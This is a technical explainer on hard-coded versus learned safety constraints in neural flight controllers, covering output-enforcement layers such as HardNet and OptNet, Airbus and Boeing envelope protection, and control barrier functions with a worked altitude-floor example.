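# Hard-coded and learned safety constraints in neural flight controllers

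## What is a neural flight controller, and what limits must it respect?

A flight controller is the software that turns measurements of an aircraft's flight into commands for its control surfaces or, in some systems, into advice on which way to steer. A neural flight controller does some or all of this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training rather than by hand-written rules. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, commercial aviation so far uses AI in supporting roles but not to fly the aircraft. Much of the research on neural controllers therefore takes place in simulators and on experimental aircraft.

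Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles, loads and altitudes in which it can fly safely. Engineers have two basic ways to keep a neural network's commands from taking the aircraft outside this envelope. They can build the limits into the computation that produces the output, so that the output stays within them whatever the weights are, or they can penalise violations during training until the network mostly stays within them.

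### Measurements in, command out

A controller works in a loop. At each time step, sensors provide the state x, the numbers that describe the aircraft at that moment. The controller computes a command u from x, and actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces, carry it out. The aircraft's response changes the state for the next step. The controller is a function u = π(x; w), where w is the network's weights.

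Dally and van Kampen (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, built a neural flight controller for a simulated Cessna Citation 500, a small business jet. Ten numbers describe the aircraft's state: three rates of rotation, three angles of orientation, airspeed, altitude, the angle of attack (the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing) and the sideslip angle (how far the nose points to one side of the airflow). The controller commands deflections of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, which mainly control pitch, roll and yaw. The control loop runs 100 times a second. One network turns an altitude error into a target for pitch, a second turns the targets for pitch, roll and sideslip into control-surface movements, and a conventional auto-throttle controls the airspeed.

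### Why engineers would use a network

Flight is nonlinear, so the same elevator movement has different effects at different speeds and angles. Engineers usually handle this with gain scheduling, in which they tune simple linear controllers, each for one known flight condition, and the software switches between them. This works as long as the aircraft behaves as its designers expected. A jammed rudder or a damaged wing changes the dynamics, and Dally and van Kampen argue that nobody can realistically prepare a separate controller for each unexpected failure. Their neural network completed a climbing turn in simulation with the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, and in another test with the ailerons at 30% of their normal effect.

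Neural networks appeal in flight control because they can approximate almost any nonlinear relation, including one that nobody has written down. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses. In indirect control, the network estimates the unknown parts of the aircraft's equations of motion, and a conventional formula computes the command from those estimates. In direct control, the network shapes the command itself.

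NASA and Boeing tested both the indirect and direct approaches on a modified F-15B fighter between 1999 and 2009. The aim, according to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), was to let a pilot keep control and land after a major failure or combat damage. In the indirect phase, networks estimated how strongly the aircraft responded to its controls, but the flight controls never fully used those estimates in flight. According to a NASA test document, the direct phase used a conventional feedback controller for basic control, while a network adjusted the controller's gains in flight.

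Emami and colleagues report that the network notably improved pitch control in tests of structural damage. In tests of control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other. Later refinements brought clear gains, but concern remained that the network could behave unpredictably in unexpected conditions, which it was meant to handle.

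Another reason to use a neural network is to save memory. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, chooses its advice from tables that engineers computed in advance. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination, the tables give an expected cost for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest cost. The five tables have nearly 90 million states each and take up several gigabytes. A widely used neural replacement consists of 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The case for this replacement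 looks weaker than it once did, because Boniol and colleagues also found a way to compress the tables' advisories exactly without a network.

### Where the weights come from

In supervised training, engineers start from examples that pair an input with the right answer. The network computes an output for each input, a formula measures the gap between that output and the right answer, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to shrink the gap. For ACAS Xu, the examples come from the tables. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that networks trained this way did as well as the original table in simulation. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 reference networks with the tables state by state and found 92 to 99% agreement where the table advises no manoeuvre, but only about 57 to 70% where it calls for a turn. Both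 findings could hold, because a network that advises a weak left turn where the table advises a strong one may still keep two aircraft apart. But engineers cannot infer from a good average how the network behaves in the states that matter most.

Reinforcement learning trains a network without examples of correct commands. The network (the "agent") flies a simulated aircraft, and after each command the simulator returns the next state and a reward, a number that scores the result. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes how training shifts the weights, over thousands to millions of these interactions, towards commands that produce more reward. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over a flight, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods also train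 a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward and guide changes to the first. In Dally and van Kampen's attitude controller, the reward is zero when the aircraft holds its targets for pitch, roll and sideslip, and falls as the errors grow. The reward does not include angle of attack, so good tracking close to a stall scores as well as good tracking with plenty of margin, unless a designer adds a term for that margin.

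### Limits on commands, states and advisories

Some limits apply to the controller's commands. An elevator can deflect only so far and move only so fast, and commanding more is useless or harmful. Dally and van Kampen found that their network's raw commands were noisy, so they had it command a change in deflection at each step and capped that change at a hundredth of the actuator limits. Checking such a limit requires only the present command and sometimes the previous one.

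Limits on the aircraft's state are harder to enforce. These include a minimum altitude, a maximum angle of attack (beyond which the wing stalls), and a maximum load factor (lift divided by weight, which is 1g in level flight). A controller cannot set any of these directly. It can move the elevator, for example, but the resulting load factor also depends on the aircraft's speed and weight. An aircraft 300 feet above its minimum altitude has not broken that limit, but if it is diving steeply enough, no available command will keep it from doing so. Engineers therefore work with a safe set, the states in which the aircraft meets its limits and from which it can continue to meet them. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) defines safety similarly, requiring every trajectory that starts in the set to stay there.

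Systems like ACAS Xu need rules that specify which advisories are acceptable for a given region of inputs. For example, a rule might forbid advising a left turn when an intruder is close and on the left. The system chooses each advisory from a short list, so an unacceptable one can't be reduced slightly to make it acceptable. The rule also applies only in some encounters, and an engineer who wants to enforce it has to define exactly which ones.

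### Hard-coded and learned constraints

A hard-coded constraint is a limit that the structure of the computation enforces, whatever the network's weights. If U(x) is the set of commands permitted in state x, then the controller's command π(x; w) lies in U(x) for every state x and all weights w. A learned constraint is a limit that the network is trained to respect through penalties for violations. Training searches for weights that make violations rare in the states it visits, but the computation itself does not rule out violations in other states.

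The cap on the Citation's control movements is hard-coded. The network's last step passes each output through the function tanh, whose value always lies between −1 and 1, and fixed arithmetic then scales that interval to the permitted range of change. Even with random weights, the network could not change the elevator command by more than the cap in one step. The aircraft might well crash, though, because the guarantee covers only the size of each change, and a series of small permitted changes can add up to a stall. To make a limit on angle of attack a learned constraint, the engineers would subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the angle went too high, and retrain the network.

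A limit can enter at three places:

```
Before flight:   training objective → weights of the network

In flight:       measurements → network → final layer → monitor → control surfaces
```

A penalty in the training objective shapes the network's weights but is not applied in flight. A fixed final layer, or enforcement layer, acts on every output and changes any forbidden command to a permitted one. A run-time monitor is separate software that also checks every command and replaces an unsafe one with a command from another source. Designers can use all three together. Kushwaha and Biron, who review both penalties and fixed filters, recommend penalties during training and a strict filter during operation.

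### The precedent: Airbus and Boeing

Airliners had computer-enforced limits long before anyone proposed having a neural network fly one. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, and software can block or resist the pilot's commands. Airbus (2023) dates its full set of protections to the A320 in 1988. They cover angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank, load factor and low energy.

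Pilots cannot override these limits in "normal law", the mode in which Airbus aircraft ordinarily fly. On the A330, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, the bank angle stops at 67 degrees with the sidestick fully over, and pitch stays between 30 degrees nose up and 15 degrees nose down. The US aviation regulator's special conditions for the Airbus A350-900 (FAA, 2014) describe a system that stops the pilot from exceeding the limit load factor "inadvertently or intentionally". They also require the limiter to leave the pilot at least 2.5g at normal operating speeds with flaps and slats retracted, because too tight a limit prevents manoeuvres the aircraft may need.

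Boeing chose envelope "protection" for the 777 instead of envelope "limiting". *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains that limiting prevents a command beyond the set limit, while protection only deters it. When a pilot rolls towards the bank limit, an actuator pushes back on the control wheel and the force rises sharply, but the pilot can still bank further by pushing harder than the actuator.

John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued for firm limits in Aviation Today (1999). He said that few airline pilots experience close to 2.5g, even in training. With a firm limit, they can pull the stick all the way back to avoid terrain and immediately get the best permitted climb, without fear of stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot, replied for the Air Line Pilots Association that excess g does less structural damage than hitting a mountain.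 A 1985 incident supports his argument. A China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew recovered at around 5g, lost parts of the tail, and landed safely. Lauber answered that Airbus's low-speed protections would have given up altitude to maintain speed, preventing the upset from developing.

Direct evidence is limited. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) reports flight tests of terrain-escape manoeuvres in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. Pilots reached their target pull-up faster and more consistently in the Airbus, and the Boeing's limits, which pilots could override, gave no distinct advantage. The evaluators still preferred the Boeing approach because designers might not have foreseen every situation, though they called this a subjective judgement. Rogers calls this risk designer error and gives the example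 of an A320 that aquaplaned on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Too little weight reached the wheels for the software to register a landing, so it blocked reverse thrust as the aircraft ran out of runway.

So the measured performance favours Airbus, at least for a manoeuvre its designers had planned for. The case for Boeing's approach depends on situations that no test programme can list in advance. Accident statistics do not settle the question, because although Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection, it includes Boeing's 777 in that group.

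Even the firm limits depend on working equipment. Airbus's protections remain active after any single failure, but certain combinations of failures move the aircraft into "alternate law", which removes some protections, or "direct law", which removes them all.

The Airbus and Boeing designs are usually labelled "hard" and "soft" respectively. In aviation, these words describe whether the pilot can override a protection, but reinforcement learning researchers use them to distinguish strict constraints from penalised ones, so the labels can cause confusion. Engineers wrote the 777's soft bank protection as fixed logic, just as Airbus's engineers wrote theirs, and a pilot can deliberately push through it. A learned constraint can fail without anyone choosing to override it, if the aircraft enters a state that training missed.

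## How can a final layer make a forbidden command impossible?

The complexity of an enforcement layer's arithmetic depends on the shape of the permitted set. If each command has its own range, the layer only has to clip each command to that range. Limits that tie commands together require some linear algebra. Curved limits generally have no one-step formula, so the layer has to move toward a permitted command through repeated corrections.

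### A range for each command

Suppose the elevator may move between −20 and 10 degrees. Clipping replaces the raw output z with min(max(z, −20), 10), so 14 becomes 10 and 6 stays 6. Sigmoid scaling computes −20 + 30σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) always lies between 0 and 1. The tanh cap on the simulated Citation's control movements works the same way, with a range centred on zero. Unlike clipping, sigmoid scaling also changes outputs that are already within the limits, and it approaches 10 degrees without reaching it.

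The allowed range can change with the state, as long as other software computes its limits first. Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues did this for a car's cruise control in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*. At each step, their software extrapolated the motion of the car ahead, allowed for a delayed response, and calculated the highest acceleration that still left room to brake. The network could choose only accelerations between that value and a lower bound. The system had no collisions in the final tests, but a car cutting in very closely could still cause one because the calculation of the upper limit did not account for that.

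### One limit on several commands

Some limits apply to a combination of commands. For example, two control surfaces might share a hydraulic supply that cannot move both at full speed at once. Control barrier functions, explained in the next section, also produce such limits. A linear limit on the list of commands u has the form aᵀu ≤ b, where aᵀu is the weighted sum a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …, and the weights a and the bound b may depend on the state.

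Min and Azizan (2024), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, start from a formula that control researchers already used to learn stable controllers. It moves a forbidden output to the nearest permitted one:

```
P(u) = u − a · max(0, aᵀu − b) / ‖a‖²
```

The quantity aᵀu − b is the excess over the limit, and the max sets the correction to zero when there is no excess. The shortest path back to the boundary is perpendicular to it, along a. Subtracting t·a from the commands lowers the weighted sum by t‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Setting t to the excess divided by ‖a‖² therefore removes exactly the excess.

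If a = (3, 4), b = 10 and the raw output is u = (4, 2), the weighted sum is 3×4 + 4×2 = 20, which is 10 more than b. Since ‖a‖² = 25, the layer subtracts 10/25 of a, or (1.2, 1.6), and the command becomes (2.8, 0.4). Its weighted sum is 8.4 + 1.6 = 10.

### Several limits at once

Applying these corrections one after another can fail because a later one may undo an earlier one. Suppose the second command must also be at least 1. Clipping (2.8, 0.4) to (2.8, 1) raises the weighted sum to 12.4, which is over the limit again.

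HardNet-Aff, the layer that Min and Azizan propose, corrects for all the limits in one step. ("Aff" stands for affine, which here means linear with a constant bound.) The limits become the rows of a matrix A and their bounds a list b, so that the requirement is Au ≤ b in every row. Both may depend on the state. The layer computes:

```
P(u) = u − A⁺ max(0, Au − b),   where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹
```

The max now applies to each row separately, giving one required reduction per limit. The pseudoinverse matrix A⁺ converts these reductions into the smallest change to the command that achieves them all.

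The formula assumes that the limits are feasible, meaning that in every state at least one command satisfies them all. It also assumes that the matrix A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others; otherwise the inverse in the formula does not exist. For limits of the form Au ≤ b, full row rank implies feasibility, because independent rows always allow a command that meets every bound exactly. This no longer holds when a row also has a lower bound, because the lower bound could exceed the upper one.

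Multiplying the corrected command by A shows why every row holds. With full row rank, AA⁺ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, so

```
A·P(u) = Au − max(0, Au − b)
```

The right-hand side equals the bound in each row where the raw output broke the limit, and the original value in every other row.

Keeping those other rows at their original values can change a command that didn't need to change. On an aircraft, enforcing a limit on the elevator could move the rudder. Suppose the limits are u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3, and the raw output is (2, 0.5), which breaks only the first limit, by 1. The rows of A are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the correction A⁺(1, 0) is (1, −1), and HardNet-Aff returns (1, 1.5). The nearest permitted point is (1, 0.5), which leaves the second command unchanged. Because HardNet-Aff holds u₁ + u₂ at its original 2.5, even though the limit allows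 up to 3, it raises the second command by as much as it lowers the first. Min and Azizan call this a parallel projection, because the output moves parallel to the boundary of each limit it already meets.

The side effect grows as the limits become more alike. If u₁ + 0.1u₂ ≤ 3 replaces u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3, the same raw output becomes (1, 10.5), which satisfies both limits but raises the second command by 10.

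Full row rank is also a tight restriction for a flight controller. In a later version of the formula, each row can have both a lower and an upper bound, so n commands can have up to 2n limits, but still only n independent rows. On the simulated Citation, setting a deflection range for each of the three commands uses all three rows, so adding a limit to protect the angle of attack breaks the assumption.

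*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that HardNet can then return a forbidden command. For example, suppose two commands have three limits: u₁ ≤ 1, u₂ ≤ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.5. Correcting the raw output (2, 0) with a more general pseudoinverse that exists for any matrix gives about (1.17, 0.17), which still exceeds the limit on u₁.

### More limits than commands

An optimisation solver can handle any number of linear limits, and Amos and Kolter's OptNet (2017) made a solver usable as a network layer. Each time the network runs, the layer solves a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear limits. If the objective is the squared distance from the network's raw output, the solution is the nearest permitted command. For training, the layer computes how that solution changes with the raw output by differentiating the equations that hold at the optimum.

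Min and Azizan's HardNet-Cvx extends the approach to any convex set, a set in which the straight line between any two permitted points contains only permitted points. In the example with two limits, a solver returns (1, 0.5). It also handles the three dependent limits, returning (1, 0), but it has to run at every control step.

CAffNet also accepts any number of linear limits, but it replaces the solver with a finite list of candidates. For each small group γ of limits, no larger than the number of commands, it computes a point at which all the limits in the group hold with equality:

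```
P_γ = u − A_γ⁺(A_γ u − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ) w
```

Here A_γ and b_γ contain only the limits in the group, and w comes from a second trainable network. The last term can move the point along the boundary but never off it, so training can determine where on the boundary the point lies. The layer discards every candidate that breaks any of the limits and returns the remaining one nearest to the raw output. At least one candidate remains if the limits are feasible. If the raw output is already permitted, the layer returns it unchanged.

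With the three limits above and w = 0, the raw output (2, 0) has six candidates, three of which are permitted: (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The layer returns (1, 0), the same answer as the solver.

The list of candidates grows quickly. Upper and lower bounds on three commands, plus two further limits, make eight limits and 92 candidates. A lighter version uses only single limits and groups of the largest size, which leaves 64. Zhao and colleagues also note that the command can be discontinuous, because a tiny change of state may make a different candidate the nearest. They report a proof that the robot in their setting still stays in its safe set, but a real control surface cannot change position instantly.

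### Formulas that can produce only permitted commands

A designer can also avoid correcting outputs altogether, by choosing a formula whose every possible value is permitted. ConstraintNet, the general method behind the cruise controller of Brosowsky and colleagues, describes the permitted set by its corners v₁, v₂, … and outputs a weighted average of them:

```
φ(z) = σ₁(z)·v₁ + σ₂(z)·v₂ + …
```

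The weights come from the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. A weighted average of the corners of a convex shape with flat sides always lies inside the shape. For the cruise controller, the corners are the lowest and highest permitted accelerations. If these are −3 and 1 metres per second squared, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give an acceleration of zero.

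No softmax weight is ever exactly 0, so training can bring the output arbitrarily close to the boundary but never onto it, which hardly matters for an elevator. Having to specify the corners is a bigger difficulty, because engineers usually have their limits as inequalities and the number of corners can grow very quickly. Independent ranges for just ten commands give a box with 1,024 corners, although a plain box can be handled by treating each command separately. If the corners move with the state, the same weights produce a different command, so the network also receives a description of the current limits as an extra input.

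Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, start from a point z₀ well inside the permitted set, which the designer computes once in advance. The network outputs an arrow v from that point, and the layer shortens the arrow if it would cross the boundary:

```
z = z₀ + min(1/κ, ‖v‖) · v/‖v‖
```

The distance from z₀ to the boundary in the direction of the arrow is 1/κ. For linear limits, κ is the largest value of aᵀv̄/(b − aᵀz₀) over all the limits, or zero if every value is negative, where v̄ is the arrow scaled to length 1. With the limit 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 10 and z₀ = (0, 0), the raw output (4, 2) is halved to (2, 1). The scaled output is slightly further from the raw output than the nearest permitted point, (2.8, 0.4), but it keeps the ratio between the two commands, which could be useful where control surfaces have to work together.

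RAYEN can also enforce several kinds of curved limit, including convex quadratic ones such as a cap on the sum of squared commands. But the permitted set has to stay the same in every state, because RAYEN finds the interior point and does much of the other arithmetic beforehand. The method therefore suits actuator limits, but not a limit that tightens as the aircraft gets lower or faster. Tordesillas and colleagues used it on a real four-legged robot to limit the torque of each joint and the total torque.

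### Permitted commands with a gap between them

To avoid an obstacle straight ahead, an aircraft might have to turn left or right at 3 degrees per second or more. Flying straight lies between these two permitted ranges but is forbidden, so the permitted set is not convex. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles sets made up of several polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. A second network, the classifier, estimates the distance from the raw output to each polyhedron, and a solver then projects the output onto the one with the smallest estimated distance.

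Fixed rules adjust the estimates before the layer chooses a piece. A piece that contains the raw output scores 0, a piece that is empty in the current state scores 1, and any other piece scores in between. The layer therefore never picks an empty piece as long as a non-empty one exists, however inaccurate the classifier is. With a poor classifier, the layer might replace a gentle left turn with a hard right one, which is permitted but clumsy. Chung and Kousik tested the method on double integrators, systems in which the command sets the acceleration of a point. These are much simpler than any aircraft.

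### Layers that only approach the limit

Iterative layers handle more general limits but do not guarantee that the output meets them exactly. DC3, which Donti and colleagues introduced in 2021, first solves for the outputs that the equality constraints determine and then takes repeated small steps to reduce any remaining violations. Its convergence guarantee covers only linear constraints, and in practice the result depends on the number and size of the steps.

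Min and Azizan trained several methods on 50 points from the middle of an interval and tested them across the whole interval. DC3 broke the limits at an average of 207 of the 401 test points, almost as many as a plain network (212), while HardNet-Aff broke none. DC3 did far better on an optimisation problem with 50 equality and 50 inequality constraints, where its violations rounded to zero. Because its performance varies this much between problems, a designer cannot assume that DC3 will enforce the limits.

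Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend HardNet to nonlinear limits. At each iteration the layer approximates the limits by straight lines at the current point and takes a cautious step towards satisfying them:

```
y_next = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)
```

The matrix J contains the slopes of the limits, r(y) contains the violations, and the positive number ε damps the step. Without damping, each step would be a HardNet projection, which has to move parallel to the limits that are already satisfied and can get stuck when those limits curve.

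In the elevator example, the output approaches the limit without reaching it in any finite number of steps. With an upper limit of 10 degrees and ε = 1, a raw output of 14 goes to 12, then 11, then 10.5. Each step halves the excess, so after ten steps the command is still 0.004 degrees too high. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks exponentially if, roughly, the limits are smooth and the violation does not level off before the output reaches a permitted point. A designer who can bound the remaining error could aim for a slightly tighter limit so that the true one holds, but this requires a separate argument for each application, which the exact layers do not.

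The table compares the methods. "Always" assumes that the limits are feasible and that they are of the kind the method handles.

| Method | Limits it handles | May they vary with the state? | Guarantee | Computation at each control step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, sigmoid | A range for each command | Yes | Always | One formula |
| Single projection | One linear limit | Yes | Always | One formula |
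| HardNet-Aff | Linear limits with independent rows | Yes | Always | One formula with a small matrix inverse |
| OptNet, HardNet-Cvx | Any number of linear limits (OptNet) or convex limits (HardNet-Cvx) | Yes | Always, to the solver's tolerance | Optimisation solver |
| ConstraintNet | Convex sets with known corners, and some others | Yes | Always | One weighted average |
| RAYEN | Linear limits and several kinds of curved convex limit | No | Always | One formula |
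| CAffNet | Any number of linear limits | Yes | Always | One formula for each candidate |
| ShardNet | Unions of polyhedra | Yes | Always, to the solver's tolerance | Classifier and solver |
| DC3 | General equalities and inequalities | Yes | Approaches the limit; proved only for linear limits | Repeated gradient steps |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | Yes | Approaches the limit under stated conditions | Repeated matrix calculations |

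### Training with the layer, or adding it afterwards

A designer can keep the layer in place throughout training or attach it to a finished network. The limit holds equally well either way. Training with the layer in place improves the command that reaches the actuators. A layer attached later may worsen the raw output that training improved, so the aircraft may not fly as well.

If the network trains with HardNet-Aff's layer, the layer's odd projection turns a raw output of (2, 0.5) into the command (1, 1.5), and the training objective scores that command. If (1, 0.5) would score better, the network can learn to output it directly, since the layer does not change permitted outputs. If the network trains without the layer, the objective never scores the projected command, so the network does not learn to avoid the projection, which triples its second command when the layer is added.

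Zhao and colleagues tried both options with a simulated wheeled robot that had to steer past three obstacles to a goal. The robot arrived near the goal without a collision when its network had trained with the layer. When they added the layer only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never arrived.

The cruise-control experiment supports the same conclusion. The network with a built-in layer had a tracking error of 1.1, against 4.8 for an ordinary network with its output clipped to the safe range. Neither network crashed in the final tests. The comparison is weaker evidence, because Brosowsky and colleagues do not make clear whether the clip was active during training.

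### When the gradient vanishes

Clipping can also interfere with training. Suppose the elevator's limit is 10 degrees, the raw output is 14 and the best command would be 6. The layer turns every raw output above 10 into 10, so changing the output from 14 to 13.9 doesn't change the command. The gradient, which measures how the error responds to small changes in the weights, is therefore zero, and the optimiser cannot use this example to correct the network.

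When a controller outputs several commands, the projection usually removes only part of the gradient. If the raw output breaks a single limit aᵀu ≤ b, the projection removes changes to the output in the direction of a but keeps changes along the boundary. If the output breaks as many independent limits as there are commands, the whole gradient disappears. It can also disappear with fewer broken limits, if the only remaining improvement lies in the directions the projection removes.

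Min and Azizan deliberately produced this failure in a tiny network with two outputs, the second of which had to stay at or below 0.9. They trained it on one example with the target (−0.5, 0.5), starting from a raw output that broke the limit. With a learning rate of 0.01, which sets the size of each training step, the first output reached its target but the second stayed at 0.9.

Adding a second training example fixed the problem. The examples share weights, so the second one's gradient also moved the raw output for the first back into the permitted region. A learning rate of 0.1 worked even with the single example, apparently because larger steps carried the output past the flat region.

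Another remedy is a warm start. The designer trains without the layer at first, penalising violations instead, and adds it once most raw outputs are permitted. Min and Azizan consider vanishing gradients rare in practice because training normally averages over many examples. They used a warm start in only one of their main experiments.

RAYEN has a similar problem. Once its arrow crosses the boundary, shortening it slightly doesn't change the command, though turning it still does. The gradients of sigmoid and softmax layers are never exactly zero, but they become very small near the ends of the range.

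### What a constrained network can still represent

A layer could satisfy every limit by ignoring the network and always giving the same permitted command, but it would be useless. So it matters how much of the network's flexibility the layer preserves. When outputs are not limited, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs as closely as desired. Min and Azizan prove a version of this theorem for HardNet-Aff.

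Suppose the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, A(x) varies continuously with the state x, and the feasibility and full-row-rank assumptions hold throughout. Then for any continuous controller f* that satisfies the limits in every state, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a network f whose corrected output P(f) stays within δ of f* in every state. A related version uses the average error instead and gives the width the network needs. With ten inputs and three commands, 11 neurons per layer are enough if the number of layers is unlimited.

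The proof shows that the layer can magnify a network's error only by a limited factor. By the ordinary theorem, some plain network f lies very close to f*. Since f* meets the limits, f can exceed them only by as much as it differs from f*, so the excess is at most ‖A‖ · ‖f − f*‖, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The layer multiplies that excess by A⁺, which gives

```
‖f* − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖) · ‖f* − f‖
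```

Because A varies continuously over a closed and bounded region, the factor in brackets never exceeds some fixed number K. Choosing a plain network with an error below δ/K (adjusted for how the error is measured) completes the proof. For a nearest-point projection onto a convex set, the factor is 1, because moving an output to the nearest permitted point never takes it further from a permitted target.

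For the limits u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3, the factor is about 3.6. For the nearly parallel limits u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + 0.1u₂ ≤ 3, it is about 21. The theorem holds for both pairs, but in the worst case the plain network must be much more accurate for the second pair.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, as the tiny network that stuck at 0.9 shows.

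## How does a limit on each command keep the aircraft safe over time?

An enforcement layer restricts the controller's current command, but whether the aircraft stalls, overloads a wing or hits the ground depends on the state it reaches several seconds and hundreds of commands later. Engineers therefore need a rule for choosing the permitted set U(x) so that an aircraft whose commands always lie in U(x) stays within its limits. One of the most widely used rules relies on a control barrier function, h, which maps the state to a number that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. The rule limits how fast h may fall.

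### Staying inside a set

A set of states is forward invariant if an aircraft that starts in it never leaves. This depends on the controller, so *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also defines a control invariant set, where some choice of commands can keep the aircraft inside indefinitely. A safe set is a control invariant set that lies within the aircraft's limits.

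The aircraft can leave the safe set only if h falls below zero, which cannot happen if dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this test to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. The test applies only on the boundary, so a controller that relied on it alone would not act until the aircraft reached a limit. Some later methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is far too strict because the aircraft could then never move closer to a limit. It could never descend towards its minimum altitude, for example.

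The modern condition lies between the two:

```
dh/dt ≥ −αh
```

The positive number α limits how fast h may fall. Far inside the safe set, where h is large, h may fall quickly. It must fall more slowly near the boundary and stop falling at the boundary. In the worst case h(t) = h(0)e⁻ᵅᵗ, which approaches zero but never reaches it. If a gust pushes the aircraft slightly outside the set, h is negative and −αh is positive, so the condition makes h rise.

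The general version of the condition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of αh. Ames and colleagues report that if some controller can keep the state inside a closed and bounded set, then h satisfies the condition for some such function, again assuming that h is smooth and its slope does not vanish on the boundary.

### Turning the condition into a limit on the command

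The calculation needs a model of the aircraft in which the command enters linearly:

```
dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u
```

Here f(x) describes how the state would change with a zero command, and g(x) how strongly each command changes it. Both can be as nonlinear in the state as the aerodynamics require. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h is

```
dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u
```

where ∇h lists the slopes of h with respect to each state variable. Substituting this into the barrier condition and rearranging gives

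```
−∇h·g(x)u ≤ ∇h·f(x) + αh(x)
```

At each moment the controller has measured x, so everything in this line except u is known. The condition therefore has the form aᵀu ≤ b, and the single projection from the previous section can enforce it. This limit on the current command is always linear, even if the safe set is curved.

The condition takes little computation to check because h and its slopes already contain the necessary information about the future, so the controller doesn't have to predict the aircraft's path. However, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) write in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that the aircraft may fly a less efficient path than a method that plans ahead would choose.

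### An altitude floor

Let d be the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, w its vertical speed (positive upwards) and u the vertical acceleration that the controller commands. Then d changes at the rate w, and w changes at the rate u.

For the obvious barrier, h = d, the rate of change is the vertical speed w, so the condition becomes w ≥ −αd, which does not contain the command u. If the condition doesn't already hold, no command can satisfy it immediately, because vertical speed takes time to change.

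The solution is to treat that condition as a new barrier. With α = 0.5, it requires w + 0.5d ≥ 0, so the rate of descent, in metres per second, may be at most half the remaining height in metres. Define h = w + 0.5d. As long as h stays non-negative, d can shrink no faster than e⁻⁰·⁵ᵗ, so the aircraft never reaches the floor. The rate of change of this new h is u + 0.5w, which does contain the command. Applying the barrier condition again with α = 0.5 gives

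```
u + 0.5w ≥ −0.5(w + 0.5d)
       u ≥ −w − 0.25d
```

Suppose the aircraft is 160 metres above the floor and descending at 40 metres per second. The smallest permitted upward acceleration is 40 − 40 = 0, so the controller may continue the descent but may not accelerate downwards. If the network keeps commanding a steeper dive, the layer applies the smallest permitted acceleration at each instant. The equations of motion then give a height above the floor of d = (160 + 40t)e⁻ᵗᐟ² and an upward acceleration of u = 10te⁻ᵗᐟ².

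| Time (s) | Height above floor (m) | Vertical speed (m/s) | Commanded acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | −40 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | −29 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 43 | −16 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 20 | −8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4 | −1.6 | 0.7 |

The pull-up peaks near 7.4 m/s² after two seconds. Adding the 1g of level flight gives a load factor of about 1.75g. The height keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Ames and colleagues generalise this construction as the exponential control barrier function. The designer differentiates h until the command appears, building a new barrier from the previous one at each step. The guarantee holds only if the aircraft starts with all of these barriers non-negative. In the altitude example, it must start above the floor and with w + 0.5d ≥ 0.

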